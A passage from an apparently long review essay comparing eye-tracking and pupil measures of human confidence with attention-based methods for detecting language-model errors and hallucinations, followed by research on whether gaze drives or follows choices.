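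Lenzoni and colleagues had predicted the opposite, based on a 2015 experiment in which Lempert, Chen and Fleming found larger pupils before less confident answers to a listening task, regardless of its difficulty. The most obvious difference between the two experiments is timing. Lempert's group measured the pupil while people were still working out the answer, when doubt may bring extra effort. Lenzoni's group measured it while people were judging an answer they had already given. If timing is the reason for the opposite results, researchers must specify when to measure the pupil before they can use it to indicate confidence, as with gaze switches.

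Lenzoni and colleagues also replicated an earlier finding that pupils were larger after errors people noticed than after errors they didn't. In previous work, pupils also widened more when people were more certain that they had made an error. A large pupil during the judgement may therefore be a sign of certainty that the answer was right or that it was wrong, and anyone relying on the answer would need to respond to these in opposite ways.

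The pupil results are more consistent than the gaze results in that the same pattern appeared in three tasks. But this pattern comes from comparing averages over many trials, and pupil size on a single trial also depends on effort, light and surprise.

### Diagnostic confidence in medicine

Few radiology studies directly compare dwell time with rated confidence, though the field seems ideal for it because radiologists already say how suspicious they find each spot. Some evidence from mammography suggests that readers are more confident after shorter looks, and that when an experienced reader looks at a spot for about a second and is highly confident, it is often a real lesion.

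This fits the choice experiments, where people were less confident in slow decisions. But dwell time alone is ambiguous, because radiologists also look for a long time at tumours they never report.

A much larger study timed how long radiologists viewed whole cases, though it did not track their eyes. In *Association between time spent interpreting, level of confidence, and accuracy*, Carney, Bogart and colleagues gave radiologists from six mammography registries test sets of 109 cases each. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Mammo Review Time Linked to Radiologist Confidence* (2012), the 119 radiologists spent longer on, and were more confident about, the images of women who were called back for further tests.

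Here the radiologists were more confident when they took longer, the reverse of the pattern in the choice experiments. This is probably because the cases differed. A suspicious mass gives a radiologist something definite to examine and report, which takes time, while a normal image does not. Among the suspicious cases alone, the radiologists might still have been less sure about the ones that took longest.

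In *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, medical residents diagnosed cases that came with a correct or incorrect suggested diagnosis, while an eye tracker recorded which information they looked at. Their confidence was practically the same whether they were right or wrong (p = .98), so even if gaze had revealed it perfectly, it would not have helped a supervisor decide which diagnoses to check. The time they spent looking at information relevant to the incorrect diagnosis also did not differ reliably between right and wrong diagnoses.

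Other studies have collected some of the data needed for a direct test. In *Investigating the association of eye gaze pattern and diagnostic error in mammography*, six radiologists judged the probability that each of 40 breast masses was malignant and rated how difficult each judgement was, while a tracker recorded their gaze. The closer a probability is to 0 or 100 percent, the more confident the judgement, so researchers could compare dwell time with confidence using the existing data.

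*Zoom behavior during visual search modulates pupil diameter* examines how zooming affects the pupil. During its eye-tracking sessions, pathologists rated each image's difficulty and their own confidence, both from 1 to 7. Researchers could use these ratings to test whether gaze predicts confidence among images of equal difficulty. Controlling for difficulty is especially important for pupil size, because *Pupil diameter changes reflect difficulty and diagnostic accuracy during medical image interpretation* links the pupil to both the difficulty of breast biopsies and the accuracy of the diagnosis.

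## Attention weights as a sign of a language model's uncertainty

Every answer from a language model comes with a measure of confidence. Before the model writes a token, it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it writes gives the probability of the whole answer, so two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 make an answer with a probability of 0.36. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often use perplexity, which corrects for length. In this example, perplexity is 1/√0.36, or about 1.7. A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token it wrote a probability of 1. A third measure, prediction entropy, is high when the model divides its probability among many possible next tokens.

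These output measures take almost no extra computation, much as response time is easy to record in a gaze study. An attention measure is useful only if it predicts errors better than they do or improves the prediction when combined with them. Output measures can be improved on because a model can give a false statement a high probability.

In the vision-language models that Mann and colleagues tested, the focus of a model's attention had almost no relationship with correctness, even though the most common inference from attention is that a focused model is confident and probably right. Researchers have had more success using attention to judge uncertainty in text, but their measures have little in common with how sharp a heat map looks.

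### How a sink makes scattered attention look focused

The usual measure of focus is attention entropy. For one head updating one token, it is

*H* = −Σ *a*ᵢ ln *a*ᵢ

where *a*ᵢ is the weight on position *i*. Dividing by ln *n*, the entropy of even attention over *n* positions, gives the normalised entropy. It runs from 0, when one position gets all the weight, to 1, when attention is even.

Attention sinks distort the normalised entropy of attention weights. Suppose a head gives 0.90 of its weight to a sink and 0.025 to each of four content tokens. The sink contributes 0.095 to the entropy and the content tokens contribute 0.369, for a total of 0.464. Dividing by ln 5 gives a normalised entropy of 0.29, which makes the head look focused. But it weights the four content tokens equally. If we remove the sink and rescale the other weights to sum to one, each becomes 0.25 and the normalised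 entropy is 1.

Suppose a second head also gives 0.90 to the sink, but gives 0.085 to one content token and 0.005 to each of the other three. Its normalised entropy is 0.24 with the sink and 0.42 without it. Only the second head favours a particular content token, but the two heads have almost the same entropy until we remove the sink.

Some measures give sinks even more influence. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) uses a version of entropy that squares the weights, −ln Σ *a*ᵢ², which gives the first head a normalised value of only 0.13. This may do little harm, because the method calculates each head's entropy separately and trains a classifier on answers already marked right or wrong. If a head's sink always takes 90 percent of the weight, the classifier can learn to use the small variations that remain. This is harder if the sink's share varies for reasons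 unrelated to the answer.

Even without attention sinks, scattered attention doesn't necessarily indicate uncertainty. Counting how often a word appears in a paragraph requires attention to many places, even when the model is confident of the total. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), a study of models that learn to reason by reinforcement learning, distinguishes attention entropy from prediction entropy. Training on tokens selected by one had different effects from training on tokens selected by the other, so the two measures are not interchangeable. This result doesn't show which better predicts mistakes.

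### The Harrison.Rad confidence score

A commercial developer has built a sink correction into a confidence score. Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, describe a model from the company Harrison.ai that answers questions about X-rays and drafts radiology reports. Its score uses three signals from the last token of an answer:

- the normalised entropy of its attention
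- how much the heads disagree about where to attend
- how much the length of the token's vector varies from layer to layer

A weighted sum of these signals gives an uncertainty value, and confidence is 1 minus that value. To correct for attention sinks, the software removes positions whose average attention exceeds a fixed threshold, rescales the remaining weights, and recalculates the first two signals. It then shows the confidence before and after the correction.

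For a chest X-ray in which the model reported a 3.5-centimetre mass, confidence fell from 0.81 to 0.79. In a conversation about an ankle fracture, it fell by 0.02 after each answer. These changes are far smaller than in the worked example, partly because entropy is only one of three signals. The small drop for the chest X-ray shows only that sinks contributed little to the score, though Mall and colleagues take it as a sign that the model's certainty was genuine.

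Removing a sink can make attention look more focused as well as less. If a sink has 40 percent of the weight, one content token has 56 percent and four others have 1 percent each, normalised entropy falls from 0.49 to 0.21 when the sink is removed. The report says that this correction can only reveal hidden uncertainty, but the "inflation" it displays fits that claim only because the formula replaces negative values with zero.

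Two of the report's examples suggest that the score may be a poor guide to correctness. Asked about Wilhelm Röntgen's famous early X-ray of a hand, the model answered correctly with a confidence of 0.76, lower than for the ordinary X-rays. Shown an artificial image of an apple inside a chest, it identified the apple as a breast prosthesis with high confidence and kept that answer when challenged. Mall and colleagues had treated steady confidence under challenge as a good sign for the mass. They describe the score as uncalibrated and leave measuring its reliability to future work, so nobody yet knows how well it separates right answers from wrong ones.

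### The lookback ratio

An earlier method asks where attention goes instead of how focused it is. A model that summarises a document sometimes adds details that the document doesn't contain. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, suspected that this happens when the model attends too little to the document and too much to what it has already written. For each head, they calculated

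lookback ratio = *C* / (*C* + *G*)

where *C* is the average weight per token of the supplied text and *G* is the average weight per token of the answer so far. Suppose a 100-token document gets 60 percent of the weight and 10 tokens of the answer get the other 40 percent. Then *C* is 0.006, *G* is 0.04 and the ratio is 0.13, even though most of the weight went to the document.

Chuang and colleagues tested LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, which has 1,024 heads and therefore 1,024 ratios, one per head. They averaged each ratio over a stretch of the answer and trained a linear classifier on these averages to predict whether the document supported that stretch. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied the labels, and people agreed with 97 percent of its judgements in a check of 70 summaries.

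The classifier had an AUROC of 0.91 for answers to questions and 0.89 for summaries. It scored 0.85 when trained on questions and tested on summaries, and 0.82 the other way round. A classifier that used the model's internal vectors did about as well. One trained on the same examples but using only the text scored 0.55 and 0.71 in those two transfer tests. This text-only classifier is the study's nearest equivalent to an item-only baseline, so the attention data do seem to have added information beyond the text.

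These tests were easier than real use because each stretch of text was known to be entirely supported or entirely unsupported. When the researchers divided the answers into chunks of eight tokens, which could mix supported and unsupported text, the two transfer scores fell to 0.66.

The heads also differed: in some, more attention to the document meant an error was less likely, while in others more attention to the model's own words did, perhaps because those heads keep the answer consistent. In the transfer from questions to summaries, a classifier using only the ten strongest heads of the first kind scored 0.65, while one using the 100 most influential heads of both kinds scored 0.83. Averaging all the heads into a single heat map would mix these opposite signals, much as counting gaze switches over a whole trial does.

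### Heads whose attention drops during errors

Chuang and colleagues did not compare the lookback ratio with output probabilities. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) made that comparison possible when they tested their own method, RAUQ (recurrent attention-based uncertainty quantification), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*.

They started from a pattern in a few heads that usually give a large weight to the preceding token. When asked what King Henry is holding in a portrait of Henry VIII, Llama-3.1 8B included a falcon in its answer. The correct answer is gloves and a dagger. In one head, the weight on the preceding token dropped sharply at "falcon". Similar drops occurred at other errors, but averaging over all the heads in a layer largely hid them.

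RAUQ turns this pattern into a score in three steps:

1. In each layer, it selects the head that gives the preceding token the most weight on average over the answer. This requires no examples of right and wrong answers.
2. It gives each token a confidence, *c*, that depends on the token's own probability, *p*, the selected head's weight on the preceding token, *a*, and the confidence of that token:
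   *c* = α*p* + (1 − α) × *a* × *c*(previous)
3. It averages the negative logarithm of *c* over the answer, and takes the highest value from the middle layers as the uncertainty.

Suppose α is 0.2, a token has a probability of 0.8, and the preceding token has a confidence of 0.6. If the head gives the preceding token a weight of 0.7, the new token's confidence is 0.16 + 0.336, or about 0.50. If the weight drops to 0.2, confidence falls to about 0.26, even though the token's probability is still 0.8. A low-confidence token also lowers the confidence of the tokens after it.

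Vazhentsev and colleagues tested RAUQ on 12 datasets of questions, summaries and translations. They discarded the answers that a score marked as most uncertain and measured how much the quality of the rest improved. On their scale, the prediction rejection ratio, 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is perfect. The table shows averages over the 12 datasets for three of the four main models.

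| Model | Probability of the whole answer | Perplexity | RAUQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.342 | 0.370 | 0.413 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.291 | 0.331 | 0.335 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.357 | 0.385 | 0.422 |

RAUQ improves on perplexity in all three, but only slightly for Qwen. The gap is even smaller in AUROC averaged over all four models, where RAUQ scores 0.716 and perplexity 0.710. The researchers also report that removing the attention weight from the formula lowers RAUQ's score for Llama from 0.413 to 0.330. This drop overstates attention's value, because the formula without attention does worse than plain perplexity, which scores 0.370.

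Attention gets even less weight in the version for instruction-tuned models, the kind most people use. That version sets α to 0.9, which leaves a weight of 0.1 for the attention term, and replaces the token's probability with a measure based on prediction entropy. Its average score on two such models was 0.379, compared with 0.365 for prediction entropy alone.

RAUQ adds less than 1 percent to the computation, and its gains are useful. But it misses errors that a model makes confidently. Most of the wrong answers it scored as low in uncertainty repeated common misconceptions.

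In the same study, a lookback-ratio classifier for Llama-3.1 8B scored 0.495 on ten datasets when trained on the dataset it was tested on, but only 0.166 when trained on the other nine. Perplexity, which needs no training, averaged about 0.385 on the same datasets. Training on labelled errors therefore made the classifier better than perplexity on familiar tasks but much worse on unfamiliar ones.

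### Divergence from even attention

A third method returns to focus, but measures it separately for each head. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, van Dijk (2026) calculates how far a head's attention is from an even spread, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When the comparison is with an even spread over *T* tokens, the formula simplifies to

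divergence = ln *T* − *H*

which is attention entropy turned upside down. In the worked example with the sink it is 1.609 − 0.464, or 1.15, so weight on a sink counts as focus here too. Like entropy, it also depends on the length of the text.

The study hypothesizes that attention may be diffuse when a model lacks knowledge, but also that a model may hallucinate when its attention is highly concentrated on misleading tokens. High divergence, which indicates focused attention, could therefore accompany either a right answer or a confident mistake. The method averages each head's divergence over the answer, then trains a classifier on labelled answers to learn whether focus in a given head is a good or a bad sign.

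The method's AUROCs for three small models were about 0.84 on trivia questions (TriviaQA), 0.78 to 0.80 on questions that require combining several facts, and 0.77 to 0.95 on school math problems. On the multi-fact questions, its AUROC with Mistral-7B was 0.78, compared with 0.55 for perplexity and 0.62 for an entropy measure.

The attention classifier's apparently large advantage over output probabilities comes from an uneven comparison. Van Dijk took the baseline figures from another paper, and the classifier had learned from labelled answers to the same kind of question, while perplexity had no training. On TriviaQA, the attention classifier scored 0.835, compared with 0.850 for another trained classifier that used internal vectors. Simple properties such as prompt or answer length predicted correctness poorly on TriviaQA, so length probably doesn't explain the result there, but other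 differences in question difficulty could.

### Masking heads to find fragile answers

Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models*, remove some of a model's attention heads instead of only observing them. They reason that several heads usually carry the information needed for a well-supported answer, so removing a few should make little difference. An answer that depends on one or two heads will be fragile, even if the model gave it a high probability.

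The model first writes its answer normally. The researchers then choose one layer, about 60 percent of the way through the model, and randomly switch off the output of each of its 32 heads with a probability of 0.15. They do this 40 times, with about five heads off each time, and record how the predictions for each token of the answer change. Their measure of fragility is

disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

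Suppose a story mentions a garden and a bedroom, and the question is where someone is. If half the masked versions give "garden" a probability of 1 and the other half give "bedroom" a probability of 1, the average prediction is 50–50, with an entropy of 0.69. Each separate prediction has an entropy of 0, so the disagreement is 0.69. If every version instead gives each place a probability of 0.5, both entropies are 0.69 and the disagreement is 0. The average prediction is equally uncertain in both cases, but the answer depends on which heads are working only in the first case. The main version of the method also discounts disagreement between similar words, such as "sleep" and "sleeping".

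The researchers remove what the heads contribute without changing or reading the attention weights. The method therefore tests attention as a mechanism and does not support reading heat maps.

Kim and colleagues tested four models on CoQA, SQuAD and bAbI, whose questions come with a passage, and on TriviaQA, where the models had to answer from memory. The table shows the results averaged over the four models, on the same 0-to-1 scale as the RAUQ results.

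| Score | CoQA | SQuAD | bAbI | TriviaQA (no passage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Prediction entropy | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| RAUQ, entropy version | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Fragility | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

No score is best on every dataset. Fragility ranks first on CoQA and last on TriviaQA. It would also have ranked first on bAbI without Llama-2-7B. Masking attention heads hardly changed that model's predictions on bAbI, so there was almost no fragility to measure.

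Kim and colleagues conclude that RAUQ does well because of its entropy term, not its attention term, but their results only partly support this. The entropy version of RAUQ did better than plain prediction entropy for all four models on CoQA and SQuAD, so something else in the formula must have helped. On bAbI, the entropy version did worse for all four.

### What attention adds to output probabilities

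Fragility and prediction entropy have a rank correlation of about 0.9 on CoQA. To find out whether fragility adds information beyond the output measures, Kim and colleagues used those measures to predict fragility, then tested whether the unexplained part still predicted errors. Researchers ran a similar test on gaze switching, which still predicted lower confidence after they controlled for response time.

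The unexplained part predicted errors when the model had a passage, with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.60 in five of six tests. In the sixth, chance could explain the result. So attention adds some information about errors beyond what output probabilities provide, but not much on average.

The extra information is more useful when the model seems confident. On bAbI, 31 percent of confident but fragile answers were wrong, compared with 10 percent of confident answers that withstood the masking. The researchers then took the answers one model had given a high probability and discarded half of them, choosing by fragility or by entropy.

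| Dataset | Errors among confident answers | After discarding the most fragile half | After discarding the half with the highest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI | 16.0% | 5.6% | 9.2% |
| CoQA | 13.6% | 7.2% | 10.8% |
| TriviaQA (no passage) | 34.4% | 14.7% | 13.3% |

Fragility could therefore help in choosing which confident answers to check when the model is working from a passage. But when answers at every level of confidence were included, adding fragility to a selector that already used the output measures made no difference.

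### Answers from a passage and answers from memory

The results for TriviaQA differ because the models had no passage. After controlling for the output measures, fragility predicted errors there no better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.49 and 0.51. Fragile answers were still wrong more often, but the output measures already accounted for this.

TriviaQA's questions could differ in kind from SQuAD's, so Kim and colleagues also compared the same SQuAD questions with and without their passages. With the passage, fragility and the probability of the answer did about equally well. Without it, fragility did worse than the probability by 0.054 (95 percent interval 0.021 to 0.088).

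This is probably because the two kinds of answer depend on different parts of the model. To answer from a passage, attention heads must move the relevant information to the position where the model writes its answer, and masking heads can expose a weak connection. Facts learned in training seem to be stored mostly in the feed-forward networks, the other main component of each layer, which process each token separately. If a stored fact is wrong, the heads may still pass it on reliably, in which case the model will give the same wrong answer even when a few heads are masked.

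This explanation is more credible because it predicted the pattern in advance. Attention still seems to contain some information about errors of memory, since attention divergence predicted correctness quite well on TriviaQA. This information may only repeat what the output probabilities already show, and van Dijk did not test whether combining the two improves prediction.

Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, similarly distinguish errors that conflict with the supplied text from errors that come from missing knowledge. If a passage states that Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998, the answer is true but unfaithful to the passage. In tests of six models, attention to the input was better suited to detecting conflicts with the text. Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers to the same question differ in meaning, was better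 at detecting missing knowledge. This makes sense because a model that ignores the passage may answer 1998 every time, while one that is guessing will often give different answers.

For the first kind, Hajji and colleagues recommend measuring the average attention weight per input token, but this average depends on the passage's length. If a passage gets 60 percent of the weight, the average is 0.006 for 100 tokens and 0.0006 for 1,000. Comparing answers about passages of different lengths could therefore make the model seem to attend less to the longer ones.

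### Which signals work on new tasks

Most classifiers in this field are trained and tested on the same kind of question. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, compared 19 signals under matched conditions, with five models and seven datasets. Each dataset had one of three formats: short answer, yes-or-no or multiple choice. The researchers trained a simple linear classifier on each signal and tested it on the same dataset, another dataset in the same format, and datasets in other formats.

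The table gives AUROCs multiplied by 100. The first column averages over all five models and the other two cover only Qwen3-8B, so small differences between columns mean little.

| Signal | Same dataset | New dataset, same format | New format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | 82.4 | 82.1 | 54.7 |
| Attention to the two preceding tokens | 81.2 | 77.4 | 53.0 |
| Internal vectors, averaged | 82.8 | 79.7 | 64.0 |
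| Internal variance | 75.6 | 76.0 | 74.6 |
| Highest token probability, averaged | 57.2 | 58.5 | 57.1 |

Lookback ratios were the best signal on new datasets in the same format, but were close to chance in a new format. One possible reason is that the ratio compares attention to the prompt with attention to the answer, and both the prompt and the answer change when a short-answer question becomes a multiple-choice one. Most of these questions also had no passage, so "looking back" often meant attending to the question and its instructions.

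Internal variance held up best in new formats. It gives the classifier only three numbers, prediction entropy and two measures of how much the model's internal vectors differ between layers, while the lookback method gives it one for every attention head. With fewer inputs, the classifier has less opportunity to learn the peculiarities of a dataset. The ranking changed considerably with another model, Gemma-3-12B, but attention signals again lost much of their advantage in new formats.

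Output probability does badly here even on familiar datasets, which is surprising given the earlier results. This may be partly because some prompts required answers in a fixed form such as "Answer: yes", and near-certain tokens like "Answer" would dilute an average over the whole response.

Output measures did better when the models wrote freely about people, places and films. Srey and colleagues trained a lookback classifier on 256 claims from biographies written by Qwen3-8B. On other claims from the same set, it had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.67 for prediction entropy. But on eight other sets, such as claims about books, cities and inventions, it averaged 0.64, compared with 0.68 for prediction entropy. Prediction entropy, which needs no training, was therefore the better choice for a new kind of text with no labelled examples.

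### Prediction without explanation

On familiar questions, classifiers that use attention weights predict a model's errors much better than programs that use eye movements predict a reader's. The best programs in EyeBench had AUROCs of about 0.57 to 0.63 for predicting comprehension, while many attention classifiers exceed 0.8. One reason is that attention weights are part of the computation that produces the answer. Researchers can also collect thousands of labelled answers from one model, whereas each person in the OneStop dataset answered only 54 questions.

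Someone looking at a heat map doesn't have that advantage. They would need to know which of perhaps a thousand heads to examine, whether focus is a good or bad sign in each, and how much of the weight goes to sinks. RAUQ needs no labelled errors, but it still relies on a rule for choosing heads and on the model's output probabilities.

The attention studies also differ from most studies of gaze and confidence, in which people rated how sure they were. The attention studies test whether a signal predicts wrong answers, and then describe that signal as uncertainty. If a classifier detects an error that the model made with a high output probability, it may be detecting something other than doubt. Similarly, someone who knows that a friend always confuses two actors can predict the friend's mistakes even when the friend doesn't feel unsure.

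A classifier that predicts errors also doesn't show what causes them. When van Dijk removed the 50 most influential heads from the classifier's data and retrained it, its AUROC on TriviaQA rose slightly, from 0.858 to 0.872. Many heads evidently contain overlapping information, so a head's importance to the classifier isn't evidence that it caused a mistake. When Vazhentsev and colleagues replaced RAUQ's attention weights with scores from another method of tracing influence through the network, RAUQ's average result barely changed, from 0.444 to 0.440.

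Srey and colleagues provide the strongest reason for caution. They gave one model's finished claims to a second model and applied a classifier to the second model's internal signals to judge whether the claims were true. This sometimes worked as well as or better than using signals from the model that wrote the claims. The second model had no access to the first model's internal signals, so the classifier must have relied on something in the text, such as an obscure subject or an unlikely date. To show that attention reveals more than this about the model that wrote an answer, researchers would need to compare that model's signals with those of another model given the same text.

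## Whether attention produces a decision or follows it

People tend to choose the option they look at longer. Looking may influence the choice, but people also look longer at things they already prefer, and they may keep looking at something after choosing it. A gaze record fits all three explanations. Attention weights raise a similar problem, since a head may attend to a word because the answer depends on it, or because earlier layers have already determined the answer. To tell causes from effects, researchers have to change attention and see whether the decision changes.

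### A model in which looking affects choice

Psychologists have long used the drift diffusion model to explain quick choices between two options. The model assumes that a person collects noisy evidence, which moves a running total up towards one option or down towards the other. The person chooses when the total reaches a limit. The drift is the average speed and direction of that movement.

Krajbich, Armel and Rangel made the drift depend on gaze in a 2010 paper, *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*. In their version, the attentional drift diffusion model, the total starts at 0. The person chooses the left option if it reaches +1 and the right option if it reaches −1. Every millisecond, the total changes by

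*d* × (left value − θ × right value) + noise

while the person looks left, and by

*d* × (θ × left value − right value) + noise

while the person looks right. The constant *d* sets the speed. The discount θ works like Brus and colleagues' "attentional effort": it is the share of its value that an option keeps while the person looks at the other one.

Suppose the left option is worth 3, the right option is worth 4, and θ is 0.3. Leaving out *d* and the noise, the drift is

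- 3 − 0.3 × 4 = 1.8 while looking left
- 0.3 × 3 − 4 = −3.1 while looking right

Someone who looks at each option for half the time has an average drift of −0.65, towards the better option. Looking left for 70 percent of the time changes the average drift to 0.7 × 1.8 − 0.3 × 3.1, or +0.33, towards the worse one. Noise keeps either outcome from being certain, but with the speed and noise that Krajbich and colleagues estimated, the extra looking would raise the chance of choosing the left option from roughly 34 percent to 58 percent.

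Those estimates come from 39 hungry students, who rated 70 snacks and then made 100 choices between pairs of them. A θ of 0.3 best fitted the group's data. The data were evidence against both a θ of 1, where gaze has no effect, and a θ of 0. When the researchers fitted the model to each student's data separately, θ averaged 0.52.

The model reproduced several links between gaze and choice. The students tended to choose the snack they had looked at last and the one they had looked at longer, even after the researchers controlled for their ratings. Their first look was no more likely to land on the snack they had rated higher, so the snacks' value did not seem to direct it.

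Krajbich and colleagues also tested a model that reverses the causation, in which people look longer at whichever snack they currently favor. When this model matched the link between looking time and choice, it predicted too many fixations. They still warned that their evidence could not establish that looking affects choice, because they had only recorded where the students looked and had not controlled it.

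### The gaze cascade

In the last moments before a decision, people look more and more at the option they are about to choose. *Gaze bias both reflects and influences preference* (Shimojo et al., 2003) describes this "gaze cascade". People judging which of two faces was more attractive looked at both about equally at first, then gradually shifted towards the one they chose. The shift was weaker when they judged the shape of the faces.

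A cascade could mean that looking strengthens a preference, which then attracts more looking. But Pleskac, Yu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Attention Biases Preferential Choice by Enhancing an Option's Value* that people who choose by reaching for an object would produce a "hand cascade" as the hand approached the chosen object, and nobody would conclude that the reach created the preference.

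Shimojo and colleagues therefore also manipulated how long people looked at each face, and this biased their preferences. Showing a face for longer did not have this effect by itself.

### Directing people's attention

Many experiments have since tried to push people's attention towards one of two options. Bhatnagar and Orquin pooled them in *A Meta-Analysis on the Effect of Visual Attention on Choice* (2022). If attention had no effect, people would choose the option their attention was pushed towards 50 percent of the time.

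| What the researchers manipulated | Choices of the favoured option | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Total exposure time | 54.1% | 52.3 to 56.0% |
| Which option people looked at last | 53.2% | 51.8 to 54.7% |
| Which option people looked at first | 50.7% | 49.7 to 51.6% |

Attention therefore does influence choice, but only slightly. Correcting for publication bias makes the effects a little smaller still.

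The attentional drift diffusion model implies a much larger effect. Suppose two snacks are both worth 4 and someone looks at the left one 70 percent of the time. With θ at 0.3, the average drift is 1.12 towards the left, and the model predicts that they will choose the left snack about 75 percent of the time. The experiments shifted attention by varying amounts, so 75 and 54 percent are not directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the model overestimates the effect of gaze.

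Pleskac and colleagues tried to find out what attention changes when it affects a choice. Attention can make things look brighter or more vivid, so it might alter what people see without altering how much they value it. They showed 61 people two circles of flickering dots, described as fish surfacing in two ponds. One group chose the pond they wanted to fish from and won points according to how many fish surfaced next. The other group judged which pond had more fish on average.

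Just before the circles appeared, a red dot flashed for 67 milliseconds on the left, on the right or in the centre. People knew it meant nothing and that they should ignore it. Even so, they tended to look first at the side where it had flashed, and they looked at that side for longer.

The flash also affected their answers. Pleskac and colleagues measured how many extra dots an option needed to make up for a flash on the other side instead of its own. In the fishing task, where the circles averaged between 110 and 150 dots, it needed 11 more. In the judgement task it needed 8. They conclude that attention increases an option's value as well as changing how people see it.

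The difference of three dots supports that conclusion, and a difference of about two remained when the researchers compared people who were equally good at telling the circles apart. But nearly three-quarters of the effect appeared when people were only judging quantity. *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making* (Tavares, Perona and Rangel, 2017) also found that directing attention biases perceptual judgements, as the model predicts. So most of attention's effect in these tasks may have little to do with liking.

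In a second experiment, Pleskac and colleagues showed the two options one at a time in the centre of the screen, so people did not need to move their eyes. Raising an option's share of the viewing time from 33 to 75 percent had the same effect as adding 39 dots to it in the fishing task and 33 in the judgement task. This conflicts with the 2003 finding that exposure alone has no effect. But longer exposure also gives people more information, and someone who partly adds up the dots instead of averaging them would favour the option shown for longer even if attention had no effect.

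### Attention and goals

If attention increases value, people should look more at things they like, whatever they are trying to do. Sepulveda and colleagues could test this because their participants sometimes had to pick the snack they wanted to avoid. People looked longer at the snack they valued more when picking one to eat, but at the one they valued less when picking one to avoid. In the dots experiment, people likewise looked longer at whichever circle they had to find, the fuller or the emptier.

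In every condition, people tended to choose what they had looked at longer. Sepulveda and colleagues conclude that attention strengthens evidence relevant to the person's goal, and that it strengthens value only when the person is looking for value. Their computer model fitted the choices much better when it used evidence for the current goal instead of value.

The same idea may explain why people were more confident when choosing between two snacks they loved. Suppose someone mostly looks at the better snack, and the other keeps 0.3 of its value. Snacks worth 2 and 1 produce a lead of 2 − 0.3, or 1.7. Snacks worth 10 and 9 produce a lead of 10 − 2.7, or 7.3, although the difference in value is still 1. When the researchers removed the gaze discount from their simulations, the effect of combined value on confidence disappeared.

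This is good evidence that goals affect where people look, but weaker evidence that looking affects what they choose, because Sepulveda and colleagues changed the goal and let people look where they liked. People might also have been looking at something they had already decided to pick. The researchers checked this by removing the last two fixations from every trial, and the link between looking time and choice remained. Looking after the decision is therefore unlikely to explain the whole link, but people may start to favour an option, and look at it more, well before they commit to it.

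### A decision slow enough to scan

Most snack choices take only a few seconds, too fast for a brain scanner to follow. In *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex*, Shevlin, Gwinn and colleagues (2025) slowed the process by having people choose between two lotteries, each with several possible snacks as prizes. Every four to eight seconds, participants saw one snack drawn at random from each lottery, and they could keep watching until they were ready to choose. They watched about six draws on average, while the researchers recorded their gaze and scanned their brains.

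People were more likely to choose the lottery they had looked at longer. This remained true when the researchers left out the final draw, so the link did not depend only on where people looked just before choosing.

Shevlin and colleagues then searched for brain activity that tracked the model's running total. Suppose the left lottery has produced snacks worth 7 and the right one snacks worth 3, and each value is weighted by the share of time spent looking at it. For someone who looked left 30 percent of the time, the left total is 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 and the right total is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, so neither lottery is ahead. For someone who looked left 70 percent of the time, the totals are 4.9 and 0.9, so the left lottery leads by 4. A brain area that tracks the running total should therefore be more active in the second person, although both saw the same snacks.

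Activity in the pre-supplementary motor area, a part of the frontal lobe that helps to prepare actions, rose with the gaze-weighted lead, beyond what the unweighted values explained. This held in several versions of the analysis. Results for other areas varied across versions, and some were the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

The scans make it more plausible that gaze affects the evidence people accumulate, but they do not establish the direction of causation, because participants chose where to look. Someone who began to favour the left lottery might have looked at it more, and brain activity reflecting this growing preference would then also have followed gaze.

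The study also suggests that gaze has a weaker effect than in the original model. Across the 20 participants, θ averaged 0.77. In the first worked example, that gives a drift of 3 − 0.77 × 4, or −0.08, while the person looks left. Even someone who looked only at the left option would drift very slightly towards the better one on the right.

### Looking after the decision

*Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* (*eLife*, July 2026) is the most direct challenge to the attentional drift diffusion model. Ian Krajbich, who helped create the model, and his two co-authors reanalysed six datasets of snack choices, including his original data and those of Folke's and Sepulveda's groups, to test two predictions.

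The first concerns people's tendency to choose whatever they looked at last. If θ is 0.3 and both snacks are worth 2, looking at one of them produces a drift of 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 towards it. If both are worth 8, the drift is 5.6. The last look should therefore predict the choice better when both snacks are appealing. In the four datasets that allowed a test, the link between the last look and the choice was unrelated to the snacks' combined value or weaker when that value was high.

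The model's second prediction concerns choices that contradict people's own ratings. If someone picks the snack they rated lower, their gaze probably contributed to the choice, so they should have looked at that snack for an especially long time. But the extra time people spent looking at the chosen snack was about the same whether or not the choice matched their ratings.

The researchers then built a model in which people decide from the values alone, and their eyes move to the chosen snack before their hand presses the key. For example, someone might look at each snack for one second, settle on the left one, and look at it for another half-second before pressing the key. The chosen snack would get 60 percent of the looking time, even though looking had not influenced the choice.

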